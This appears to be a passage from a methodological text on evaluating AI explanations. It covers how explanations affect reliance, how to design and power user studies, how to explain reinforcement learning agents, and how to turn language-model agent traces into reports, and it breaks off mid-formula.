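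Explanations can appear to improve reliance by making people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment on advice from an AI that combines several types of input. Written explanations increased appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice. The increase was 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and 3.8 when it gave separate advice for each type of input. But the experiment found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

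Appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at spotting mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an explanation makes people accept 5% more of its advice, whether right or wrong. They then accept four more right answers and one more wrong one, so the share of cases they handle appropriately rises by three percentage points. If the AI were right in only 20 of the 100 cases, the same explanation would lower the share by three points.

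Showing people the underlying evidence may encourage more checking than giving them an argument. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could consult both the AI's explanations and the evidence behind them. Those who used the explanations reported relying on the AI more, and those who used the evidence reported relying on it less. But sceptical people may have been more likely to look at the evidence, so this doesn't show that evidence makes people more sceptical. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

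The same study illustrates why evaluators shouldn't measure reliance with a questionnaire alone. People who reported relying on the AI more followed its advice more often, but participants' answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Even if the answers had matched behavior perfectly, they wouldn't have shown whether the advice people followed was correct.

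### Were the tasks unsuitable?

Defenders of explanations can reply that many of the disappointing studies used tasks in which explanations had little chance of helping. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, judging reviews may have been too easy for explanations to save much effort, and the arguments for the logic questions may have been too hard to follow. People needed only about 17 seconds per review, which is consistent with that task being easy.

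Explanations could add almost nothing in the product-review data that Guo and colleagues examined, which supports part of the reply. But other decisions leave room for improvement. Using hospital records, Guo and colleagues estimated that an ideal reasoner who considered each patient's details when deciding on a biopsy would do about 25% better than one who treated every patient alike. A doctor would already get some of that gain without an explanation.

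A lack of room for improvement can explain why explanations don't help, but not why they do harm. On the beer reviews and logic questions, people were worse at resisting wrong advice when they saw an explanation than when they saw only a confidence score. The effort of checking an explanation can't fully explain this harm either, because the written directions in the mazes were hard to check, yet people overrelied on the AI about as much with them as with no explanation.

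The difference may come from what the explanations contained. In the mazes, a wrong answer always came with a path through a wall. In the logic test, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at similar length. Such an argument gives people a reason to accept a wrong answer but no easy way to notice the mistake. Language models' written explanations can have the same problem, so making them shorter or easier to read may not be enough to help people notice mistakes.

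Researchers can call almost any task unsuitable after a study has failed. That reply becomes testable if they say beforehand why the explanation should help. The lender could first time how long a few officers take to find some of the AI's mistakes with and without the attributions. If the attributions don't help officers find mistakes faster or find more of them, the lender has little reason to expect better loan decisions.

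## Designing a user study of explanations

If the timing test goes well, the lender can plan a full study of whether attributions help its officers make better loan decisions. It has to settle most of the design before anyone takes part, because analysis can't make up for a missing comparison group.

### Participants

A study that makes a claim about loan officers should test loan officers, but they are scarce and their time is expensive. Crowd workers, whom researchers recruit and pay through websites, are much easier to find. Of the 22 reliance studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and the average study had 309 participants. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies, 75 of which mainly involved people with medical training. The average there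 was 34.5 participants.

Participants' expertise can change a study's result. One study in the healthcare review found that explanations helped the most experienced participants more than the AI's answer alone did, while the least experienced did worse with them. Results from other studies in the review conflict on how much experience matters. A lender that tests students instead of loan officers could therefore conclude that an explanation is harmful when it would have helped the officers, or the reverse. Crowd workers are a reasonable choice for testing claims about people in general, such as whether they can read a certain kind of chart.

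If only a dozen officers are available, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend a thorough qualitative study, for example with interviews, over a statistical test too small to detect an effect.

### The task

A study of how explanations affect decisions should ask people to make those decisions. Many studies instead use forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the two tasks lead to the same conclusions.

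Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, each with the question of whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered the same question correctly 75% of the time. Its explanations were either photographs of four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the substitute task, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answers with explanations. Everyone who received explanations saw each kind for half of the session.

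| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Substitute task** | | |
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| People who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Real task** | | |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| People who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

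Results from the substitute task didn't indicate that people would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes with the ingredient list, and they predicted the opposite of people's actual preferences. Ratings from the real task were also misleading, since people trusted the ingredient list more but did worse with it when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two explanations, so reporting only that figure would have hidden the problem.

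Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from effort. Nobody can predict the AI's answer without studying the explanation, but people who judge a meal can skip the explanation and accept the advice. The ingredient list took more thought, so they may have skipped it more often. An interview study fits this account. In it, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the substitute task. Talking may have made them examine the explanations more carefully. Researchers should therefore run think-aloud sessions as a separate study.

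The evidence covers one pair of explanations in one domain, although a second run of both experiments gave the same main results. It shows that researchers who want to make claims about decisions need to test decisions, but it doesn't show that forward simulation is useless.

The AI can be real or simulated, and about a third of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review simulated it. Simulation lets researchers control the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues placed them at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23 for every participant, so no group could lose trust earlier than another just because it saw a mistake sooner. But invented explanations may be neater than the ones a real method produces, so the results may not apply to real explanations.

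### Comparison groups

The lender could randomly assign its officers to four groups. The results here are invented.

| Group | What officers see | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The application | 60% |
| AI only | The application and the AI's answer | 74% |
| Meaningless explanation | The same, with attributions computed for a different applicant | 77% |
| Real explanation | The same, with the applicant's own attributions | 78% |

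Officers with real explanations beat officers without AI by 18 points, but 14 of those come from the AI's answer. Another 3 come from seeing something that looks like an explanation, perhaps because it makes officers look at the application again. Only 1 point comes from the content of the attributions. If the study compared only officers without AI and officers with real explanations, all 18 points would seem to come from the explanation.

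The meaningless explanation should look like the real one and have the same length. It should also be taken from another applicant who got the same answer from the AI, because attributions that point towards approval would look odd next to a refusal. Even then, it may mislead people. If it lowered their accuracy to 70%, the real explanation would appear to add 8 points, although it adds only 4 compared with showing the AI's answer alone. The lender therefore needs the AI-only group as well.

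In Buçinca and colleagues' real task, people got 46% right without AI, 68% with the AI's answers, and 74% with its answers and explanations. No group was given meaningless explanations, so the study can't show whether the 6-point gain from adding explanations came from their content. Since the AI alone was right 75% of the time, even the best group did no better than it would have by always accepting the AI's answers.

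Alternatively, each officer can work under several conditions. This needs fewer people because it compares officers with themselves, but what they learn from one explanation may affect how they use the next. Varying the order, as Buçinca and colleagues did, keeps general improvement with practice from favouring one explanation. But varying the order doesn't help if seeing the real attributions teaches officers to spot the meaningless ones.

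### Questionnaires

The main measure depends on the purpose of the explanation. For loan decisions, it would be either the accuracy of participants' decisions, reported separately for right and wrong AI advice, or the reliance ratios. Most studies also ask participants for their opinions.

Robert Hoffman and colleagues proposed a set of questionnaires for studying explanations in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). The satisfaction scale asks how far people agree with statements such as that the explanation is detailed enough and helps them understand how the system works. The trust scale asks whether they have confidence in the system and find it reliable. The answers help researchers find out whether people would be willing to use a system and what annoys them about it. As Rong and colleagues describe it, Hoffman's framework also covers people's mental models (their picture of how the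 system works), their curiosity and their performance.

A high trust score is a good result only if the system is trustworthy. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid the bias than when truthful ones revealed it. Raees and Papangelis add that people can trust a system highly just because it agrees with them, and can rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative.

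*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) offers some evidence on the other side. It compared several explanation methods, using different people for each, and found that scores on a combined questionnaire correlated with performance as well as trust. The questions fell into three groups, about transparency, usability and how easily people could simulate the system. Answers within each group were consistent (alpha of 0.81 to 0.83, where 1 is the maximum). The researchers identified these groups after collecting the data, so a new study would have to confirm the result. A correlation also wouldn't guarantee that the explanation with the higher score leads to better decisions, as the ingredient list shows.

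Healthcare studies rely heavily on participants' opinions. Of 82 studies, about 30 measured trust, while 23 measured how well people performed. Of the 33 that looked at understanding, only 2 used questions designed to test people's mental models. Most studies used their own questionnaires and almost none reused earlier questions, so their results are hard to compare.

### How many people

Suppose the lender cares about a difference of 6 percentage points in accuracy, and officers' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, meaning that about two thirds of them score within 15 points of the average. The effect size is the difference divided by the standard deviation, 6/15 = 0.4. The lender wants 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. It also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of people per group is then approximately

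n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 / 6)² = 2 × 7.84 × 6.25 = 98

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. A more exact calculation gives about 100. In the meal study, about one person in ten failed simple attention checks such as naming the colour of the sky. If the lender expects similar losses, it should recruit about 111 people per group.

Halving the difference a study must detect quadruples the number of people it needs. Detecting 3 points would take about 400 people per group, and detecting the 1 point that separated real from meaningless explanations in the invented results would take about 3,500. No lender would recruit that many officers for so small a gain. A lender should decide what gain would justify the cost of the explanations and plan the study to detect it.

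Of the 41 purely quantitative studies in the healthcare review, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only 6 of those 21 acknowledged their sample size as a limitation. By the same kind of calculation, a study with two groups of 8 would need a difference of about 23 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Studies that compare people with themselves can detect smaller differences.

### How many cases per person

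Officers' scores vary because of differences in ability and luck on particular cases. With 20 yes/no decisions and an average accuracy of 70%, luck alone gives a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the total standard deviation is 15 points, differences in ability would account for a standard deviation of about 11, since 10² + 11² is close to 15². Giving each officer more cases reduces the variation from luck but not from differences in ability.

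| Cases per person | People needed per group | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 144 | 1,440 |
| 20 | 98 | 1,960 |
| 40 | 75 | 3,000 |
| 80 | 64 | 5,120 |

The lender would need about 52 people per group even if each person judged an unlimited number of cases. Officers may also get tired and stop reading the explanations long before the eightieth case.

The lender needs to count the AI's mistakes separately. If the AI is right on 80% of 20 loans, each officer sees only 4 pieces of wrong advice, which is very few for measuring overreliance. The lender can include more mistakes, as Schemmer and colleagues did by making half the advice wrong, but officers may then trust the AI less than they would at work.

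### Why 2,000 answers are not 2,000 observations

One hundred officers who judge 20 loans each give 2,000 answers, but answers from the same officer tend to be alike. An officer who misreads the minus signs in the attributions will probably misread them on every loan, so the twentieth answer from that officer gives the lender less information than an answer from someone new. With the figures above, the 2,000 answers carry about as much information as 930 independent ones. When there is no real effect, an analysis that treats all 2,000 as independent would still find one in about 18% of studies instead of 5%.

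Buçinca and colleagues' study apparently has this problem. It reports 2,014 degrees of freedom for its test of explanations against the AI's answers alone. That is exactly 84 people times 24 answers, minus 2, as expected for a test in which every answer counts as an independent observation. The reported p-value is 0.02. If people's ability varied as much as in the loan example, the correct value would be around 0.15, so the 6-point gain may be due to chance. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation doesn't have this problem, because it used one result per person for each kind.

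The simplest remedy is to calculate one accuracy score per person and compare the scores. A mixed-effects model, which estimates how much people and cases differ, uses more of the data. It can also account for the 20 loans being only a sample. If all the officers judge the same 20 loans, the attributions may look helpful because they happen to suit two or three of those loans, and recruiting more officers won't reveal this.

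### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. The lender's plan should specify one main measure, the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the statistical test.

Planning the analysis in advance matters because a study of explanations can produce many results. If the lender compares ten unrelated measures at the 5% level and the explanation affects none of them, there is a 40% chance of at least one "significant" difference (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The lender could then report that attributions improve confidence, or speed, and leave out the other nine measures. With a plan, the lender can still report unexpected findings, and readers can check which ones they were.

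The plan should also define what would count as no useful effect. If the lender needs a gain of 6 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to +3, the lender can drop the attributions. An interval from −4 to +10 is also not statistically significant, but it leaves the question open because it includes 6.

### Language models as participants

Because human participants are expensive, some researchers have tried replacing them. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) had 14 language models that can also read images act as the participants in adapted versions of five earlier studies. They compared the models' rankings of the explanations with people's rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is the same and −1 when it is reversed.

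| Human study | Human result | Models' result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict blood alcohol levels | Counterfactuals 63.6%, causal explanations 61.4%, no explanation 59.0% | 8 of 14 gave the same order |
| Judging people's incomes with AI advice | Similar cases, then no AI, then attributions | 4 of 14 gave the same order |
| Improving a medical model | Combined explanations, then data summaries, then explanations of the model | 6 of 14 gave the same order, and 2 leaned the opposite way |
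| Choosing a film | Ratings of six kinds of explanation | Correlations from 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Acting on advice after a loan refusal | Less willing to make larger changes | Correlations from 0.15 to 0.76 |

Three explanations can be ranked in six ways, so a model that guessed would match the human order about 2 times in 14. Eight matches are well above that, but four are not very convincing. The models also did a different task from the people in the first study. Because the models might already have known the formula for blood alcohol, they learned an invented rule with unnamed features instead.

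The clearest failure came from a second version of the advice study, in which participants had to identify people's professions from short biographies. The models were so accurate without help that explanations could make little difference, so Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main results. On the medical task, some models had trouble interpreting the information or using feedback from earlier attempts.

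A language model can rank explanations in the same order as people do even when its scores differ from theirs. Suppose people score 70% with explanation A and 64% with explanation B, while the model scores 92% and 85%. Its scores are too high by 22 and 21 points, but these errors nearly cancel when we compare A with B. If its scores were too high by 15 points on A and 22 on B, it would score 85% and 86% and rank B first. Kenny and colleagues show that the model's order matches people's when the difference between its two errors is smaller than the gap between people's scores. But checking this for a new explanation requires testing people, and the gap is smallest when the two explanations are similar.

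Collecting more responses from a model doesn't solve this. With 300 responses instead of 100, the share of comparisons with the same result as in the full data rose from 93.4% to 96.7%. The full data came from the same model, so these figures measure the model's consistency with itself, not its agreement with people.

Group averages also leave out much of what a user study is meant to find. Baer and colleagues' average of 69% hid that some people had learned to predict the AI while others were close to guessing. Kenny and colleagues caution that the variation in one model's repeated answers doesn't reproduce the differences between people. A model that has to process the whole prompt may also not show the behaviour that mattered in the meal study, where people probably skipped explanations that took too much effort.

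The human results aren't certain either. The analysis treats each human ranking as fixed, although the groups in the blood alcohol study were only about 2 points apart and not every difference was statistically significant. A model could match a ranking that would change if someone repeated the study. Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulated participants to complement user studies, for example to choose which explanations to test on people. The lender could use simulated participants to find confusing instructions before it involves its officers, but not to claim that the attributions help officers.

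### A checklist for reading a study

Mueller and colleagues recommend that researchers report their participants, instructions, procedures, tasks, measures, conditions and controls as fully as experimental psychologists do. With those details, a reader can check the following points.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Who took part? | The claim is about doctors, but the participants were crowd workers |
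| What did they do? | They predicted the AI's output, and the paper claims better decisions |
| What did the explanation compete with? | The only comparison group had no AI |
| Could any explanation have had the same effect? | No group received a meaningless one |
| What is the main result? | It is a rating of trust, satisfaction or understanding |
| What happened when the AI was wrong? | The paper reports only overall accuracy |
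| Was the study large enough? | The authors found no significant effect and conclude that there is none, but the confidence interval includes useful gains |
| What did the analysis count? | The degrees of freedom are close to the number of answers instead of the number of people |
| When did the authors choose the measure and the exclusions? | There is no dated plan, or the paper departs from it without saying why |
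| Were the participants human? | Language models supplied the answers, and nobody compared them with people on the same task |

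## Explaining agents trained by trial and error

The loan model gives one answer per applicant. A reinforcement learning agent makes a series of choices, and each one changes the situation it faces next. It learns by acting, receiving a numerical reward or penalty, and adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation (or state). Many of these agents estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring and take the action with the highest estimate, known as its Q-value:

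Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here s is the state, a is the action, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step counts as 10 × 0.9² = 8.1.

A Q-value explains very little by itself. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that goes down around a wall although going up looks shorter. Going down has a higher Q-value because the upper route passes some stairs, where the robot received penalties during training. The Q-value merges those penalties into a single number, so it doesn't show that the stairs are the reason. A user who knew about the stairs could block them off and get the robot to take the shorter route.

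The reason for an agent's action therefore lies in the action's expected consequences. People may also want to know about more than one action, such as how the robot generally behaves near stairs. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, showed sample explanations to 82 people, who tended to prefer those about the whole policy to those about a single action. This pilot study measured preferences, so it doesn't show which kind helps people more.

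### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition splits a Q-value into the types of reward it is made of. Suppose an agent in a war game has two options:

| Action | Damage dealt | Damage taken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | +6 | −5 | 1 |
| Retreat | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The agent attacks because the total for attacking is 1 and the total for retreating is 0. The parts show that attacking gains 5 more points for damage dealt and loses 4 more for damage taken, so the agent is accepting heavy damage for a slightly larger gain. The totals would be the same if attacking were worth +1 for damage dealt and 0 for damage taken, and retreating 0 for both, but the agent would then expect no damage from attacking. The parts also show that the agent would retreat if the expected damage from attacking rose above 6.

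To get these numbers, the designer divides the reward into types before training, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type c:

Q(s, a) = Σ over c of Q_c(s, a)

The agent uses this sum to choose its action, so the parts are faithful by construction. But they are predictions and can be wrong. If attacks actually lose only 2 points on average, the −5 would still be part of the reason for the agent's choice, but it would also show that the agent had learned the wrong value.

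Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, found a mistake of this sort in their own agent. It predicted large penalties for harming its allies even when it attacked enemies, because it had sometimes attacked allies at random during training and the resulting penalties had affected its estimates. Only 8 of the 124 participants noticed, and all 8 had seen the decomposed rewards.

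The drawback is that the agent has to be built this way. Alabdulkarim and colleagues instead train extra models alongside an ordinary agent, one for each source of reward, to estimate how strongly that source affects each state. This leaves the agent unchanged, but the estimates are not exact. In a simple grid game, adding them up predicted the agent's actions correctly 72% of the time.

### Other ways to explain a policy

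A saliency map highlights the parts of the agent's input that most affected its choice, so it is a feature attribution for one moment. Anderson and colleagues made their maps by changing one property of the game at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and recording how much the Q-value changed. Such a map can show that the agent's choice depended on an enemy tank, but not what the agent expected to happen after attacking it.

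Contrastive explanations compare the agent's course of action with one that the user proposes. The method of van der Waa and colleagues adds a bonus to the Q-values of the user's proposed actions, so that the agent would follow them, and then simulates both courses. It translates the simulated states into concepts people know, such as "in the forest" or "in a trap", and reports only the differences. If both routes go through the forest but only the user's ends in a trap, the explanation mentions only the trap. The method needs a simulator or a learned model of the environment, and errors in that model will produce errors in the explanation.

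Causal explanations connect an action to its results using a graph of which variables affect which others. For the war game, the graph might show that losing health makes the agent easier to destroy, which ends the game. This may be true of the game but not be the reason the agent retreated. *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions! An Evaluation Of AI Agent Transparency* (Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan, 2026) tested explanations of reinforcement learning agents with and without people. The tests without people revealed faithfulness problems with the causal explanations.

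A counterfactual state is a situation in which the agent would have acted differently. A counterfactual can be hard to reach, like that of the loan applicant who could earn more only by changing employer. In games, two positions may look almost identical but be many moves apart. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) therefore searches through sequences of actions from the current state. It favours states that take few actions to reach, that the agent would be likely to reach by following its own policy, and in which it would still choose the other action if chance events intervened. In one test game, the agent must shoot a dragon, and trees can grow back and block its shot.

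Summaries show people selected moments from the agent's behaviour. One way to select them is to choose moments with a large gap between the best and worst Q-values. A moment when the agent's options are worth 8 and −20 matters more than one when they are worth 1 and 0. But the most important moments may all be alike. When Gajcin and Dusparic used the selection program HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, it picked mostly situations in which the agent should shoot, so they changed it to include a wider range of Q-values. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested summaries of how teams of robots divide and order their tasks. People correctly answered more questions about the robots' coordination with these summaries than with a separate graph for each robot.

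### Reward bars and saliency maps

User studies of these explanations are uncommon. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study.

Anderson and colleagues ran their study with 124 people who had never taken an AI course. All watched an agent play a simple war game. One group saw only the game, another also saw saliency maps, a third saw bars showing the decomposed rewards, and a fourth saw both. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted which of four objects the agent would attack, then saw its choice along with any explanation their group received. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

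Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with none (p = 0.005), but this doesn't show that either explanation is useless alone. Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was less conclusive (p = 0.086).

People's predictions of the agent's actions didn't improve over the session, and which explanation helped depended on the situation. At one decision point, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. Everyone who saw only reward bars got this wrong, apparently because they didn't know how much the agent considered its own health, which the saliency maps showed. At three other points, people who saw both reward bars and saliency maps predicted worst, and people who saw no explanation predicted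 best. One participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some of those with both tried to consider everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

### Predicting the agent's next action

Alabdulkarim and colleagues got a clearer improvement in predictions, on an easier task. An agent had to reach a green square by going up or down, and some coloured shapes on the way were dangerous, but the 81 participants didn't know which. The researchers arranged for every participant's first-round prediction to be wrong, so that everyone had something to learn. The table shows how many predicted both of the next two rounds correctly.

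| Explanation after each round | Both predictions right |
|---|---|
| Comparison of the two routes' dangers and rewards | 85.7% |
| Average Q-value of each route | 66.7% |
| Map of Q-values | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

People shown the comparison of routes did significantly better than people given no explanation, but not significantly better than people given the other explanations. With about 20 people per group, the advantage over no explanation could be anywhere from 4 to 57 percentage points, by a rough calculation. The comparison also explicitly stated the one fact people needed for the next round, for example that the blue obstacles were dangerous. The behavior of real agents rarely depends on a single fact that fits in one sentence.

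Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with an earlier method for generating counterfactual states. After attention checks, 63 people remained in the group that saw RACCER's explanations and 58 in the group that saw the earlier method's. In new situations without explanations, the RACCER group correctly predicted 76.2% of the agent's actions and the other group 70.9% (p = 0.0185). Every participant saw counterfactuals, so the study can't show whether either method is better than giving no explanation.

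The earlier method was also a weak baseline. In tests without people on this game, the agent took the action that the explanation claimed in only 58% of the earlier method's counterfactual states, compared with all of RACCER's. If the explanations shown to participants were similar, replacing many false ones with true ones gained only about 5 points. Participants also chose which of two agents would suit someone who wanted to save costs, and which would suit someone in a hurry. Guessing would have given 50%; the RACCER group was right 53.2% of the time and the other group 58.6%. The difference between the groups was not significant.

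### Objective measures

People can predict an agent's next move without knowing what it is trying to achieve. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) collects several measures based on people's answers or results rather than their opinions. The questions below apply them to the war game.

| Measure | What people answer or do | Main weakness |
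|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will the agent attack or retreat? | One action says little about a run of hundreds |
| Goal | Which of these goals is the agent pursuing? | Researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | What will it try to achieve in the next few steps? | There is no agreed way to determine the right answer |
| Change of action | What would have to change for it to retreat? | A counterfactual explanation may contain the answer |
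| Team result | People play alongside the agent, and researchers record the score | A team can do well without an explanation |

They also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, or only a description of the agent's next action.

Towers and colleagues used the goal measure in the video game Ms. Pacman. They trained four agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred participants answered four questions with each of four explanations, choosing the agent's goal from the list of four goals. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

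| Explanation | Right goal | Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent playing on from a similar situation in its training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but did little better than guessing with it. Those who were "very confident" with this description were right only 20.8% of the time. Participants felt they understood the reward forecast least, but their accuracy with it was the second highest. Most of its advantage came from the agent that tried to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards. People identified that goal 50.5% of the time and the other three about 30% on average.

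The description of the next action is close to the minimal comparison that Gyevnar and Towers recommend, and the video scored 24 points higher. But no group watched an ordinary recording of the agent playing, so people may have benefited just from seeing more of its behaviour. Towers also helped develop three of the four explanations, including the two that did best, so an independent replication would be valuable.

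### What ratings miss

Preferences can be even less informative when a language model writes the explanation. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, explained the behaviour of simulated rescue workers. They trained a decision tree to imitate each agent, then had a language model turn the tree's rules for the current situation into an explanation. For comparison, the language model also wrote explanations from examples of the agent's actions. Half of those explanations contained invented facts or reasoning.

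Forty participants, who could see what the agent went on to do, gave 1,106 answers about which of two explanations was more helpful. They preferred the explanations based on the tree to those based on examples. But this preference was about equally strong whether or not the competing explanation contained invented content. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether people failed to notice the invented content or didn't mind it. Either way, the preference doesn't show that people recognised the more accurate explanation.

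Recent studies still rely on ratings. *CausalXRL* (2026) asked participants to rate causal graphs for qualities such as understandability, and to say how much they trusted the agent. Some participants could inspect causal models of particular moments. The control group instead got SHAP values (approximate Shapley values) and could also look back at earlier states, which the others couldn't. If the groups differ, it will be hard to tell whether the type of explanation or the access to earlier states was responsible. *ReShap* (2026) includes an objective test in which people work out an agent's action from a readable version of its policy. However, its "trust calibration" task asks people how much they trust agents they have watched. These ratings measure calibration only if researchers compare them with the agents' performance.

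Heinrich and colleagues found that results also depended on whether they measured how well people predicted an agent's behaviour or how useful people found its explanation for understanding it. An evaluator who needs to know both should therefore measure each one.

### What carries over to agents built on language models

The reason for an action is still what it leads to. Contrastive questions are also still useful, such as why the agent that booked the wrong flight searched for 21 May instead of 12 May.

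Evaluators can also adapt the goal test. They could secretly instruct one booking agent to find the cheapest fare and another to favour a particular airline, then give people explanations of the resulting runs and ask which instruction each agent had. The evaluators would know the right answers. A comparison group that saw only the bookings would show how much people can work out without explanations.

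Reward decomposition doesn't transfer directly to language-model agents. A language model may have had some training by trial and error, but when it books a flight, it generates text and normally doesn't calculate an expected reward for each possible action. It then has no Q-values to split into parts or to use for selecting important moments. Predictions of its next action are also harder to score, because it could write countless different searches or messages, whereas the agent in the war game could only attack one of four objects.

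Simulating alternatives is also harder. A program can restart a game from the same position thousands of times, but replaying a booking from the payment step would require a working copy of the airline's website. Even for reinforcement learning agents, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. However, unlike an agent in a grid world, a booking agent leaves a readable record of its messages and tool calls.

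## Turning the record of an agent's run into an explanation

An explanation of an agent's run can only be as detailed as the record the system kept during it. If the airline's confirmation for 21 May were the only record of the flight booking, nobody could tell whether the agent misread the request, searched for the wrong date or picked the wrong flight from a correct list.

### What the record must contain

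The survey *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) recommends making anything that can influence an agent's later behaviour observable to the people who need it. The table applies the main items to the flight.

| What to record | In the flight booking | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The request for a refundable flight on 12 May | Whether the user or the agent got the date wrong |
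| Actions, in order | Search, choose a fare, pay | Whether the agent looked up the fare rules before paying |
| Tool inputs | The date 21 May in the search | Whether the agent asked for the wrong day or the website returned it |
| Tool outputs and errors | The list of flights and the booking summary | Whether the agent had the information to notice the mistake |
| State changes | The date held in the agent's memory | When 12 became 21 |
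| Times | When the summary arrived and when the agent paid | Whether a person had time to step in |
| Identity of each agent | Which agent searched and which one paid, if there were several | Which agent passed on the wrong date |

Raza and colleagues would also record the agent's plans, including the options it rejected, and any safety rules that applied. They propose bundling the essentials of each run into a "Minimal Explanation Packet", with digital signatures that reveal whether anyone has altered it. They have not tested the packet with users.

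The idea of such a record is older than language-model agents. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. Investigators have to work out from the recorder's data why a plane crashed, and people reading an agent's trace have to work out why the agent acted as it did.

### Why a trace is not yet an explanation

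A trace can satisfy a legal duty to keep logs without helping its reader understand why the agent acted as it did. One problem is that traces can be very long. In the evaluation by Vineis and colleagues described below, some traces, together with the prompt, could exceed 250,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes).

Another problem is that a trace contains only what happened. The flight agent never checked whether the fare was refundable, and no entry in the trace shows this. A reader has to compare the agent's actions with the user's request to notice the missing check.

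The order of events doesn't establish what caused what, either. The agent received the booking summary and then paid, but it might have paid no matter what the summary contained. Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Systems*, argue that explanations of systems like this should cover which tools an agent used and how the results influenced its behaviour. To find out whether the summary influenced the payment, someone would have to rerun the agent from step 4 with a different summary and see whether it still paid.

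### From the trace to a report

Vineis and colleagues developed a method that first turns a trace into a structured report and then turns the report into a short narrative. It has six steps:

1. A program converts the trace into a standard sequence of steps. It separates what the agent produced, such as notes and tool inputs, from what came back from outside, such as tool outputs.
2. The method splits the user's goal into requirements that someone could check separately. For the flight, two of them are "the flight is on 12 May" and "the fare is refundable".
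3. For each step, a language model marks whether the agent acts as if each requirement were settled, judging by its next action. It also marks whether the trace contains evidence for the requirement, and cites the entries that support each mark.
4. Ordinary code discards marks that cite a missing entry or one of the wrong kind. An optional check asks whether the cited entry really implies the requirement.
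5. Code compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence and attaches a label.
6. A language model writes the narrative from the report alone.

The label for requirement r after step t depends on three values, each of which is yes or no:

label = f( β, ε_int, ε_ext )

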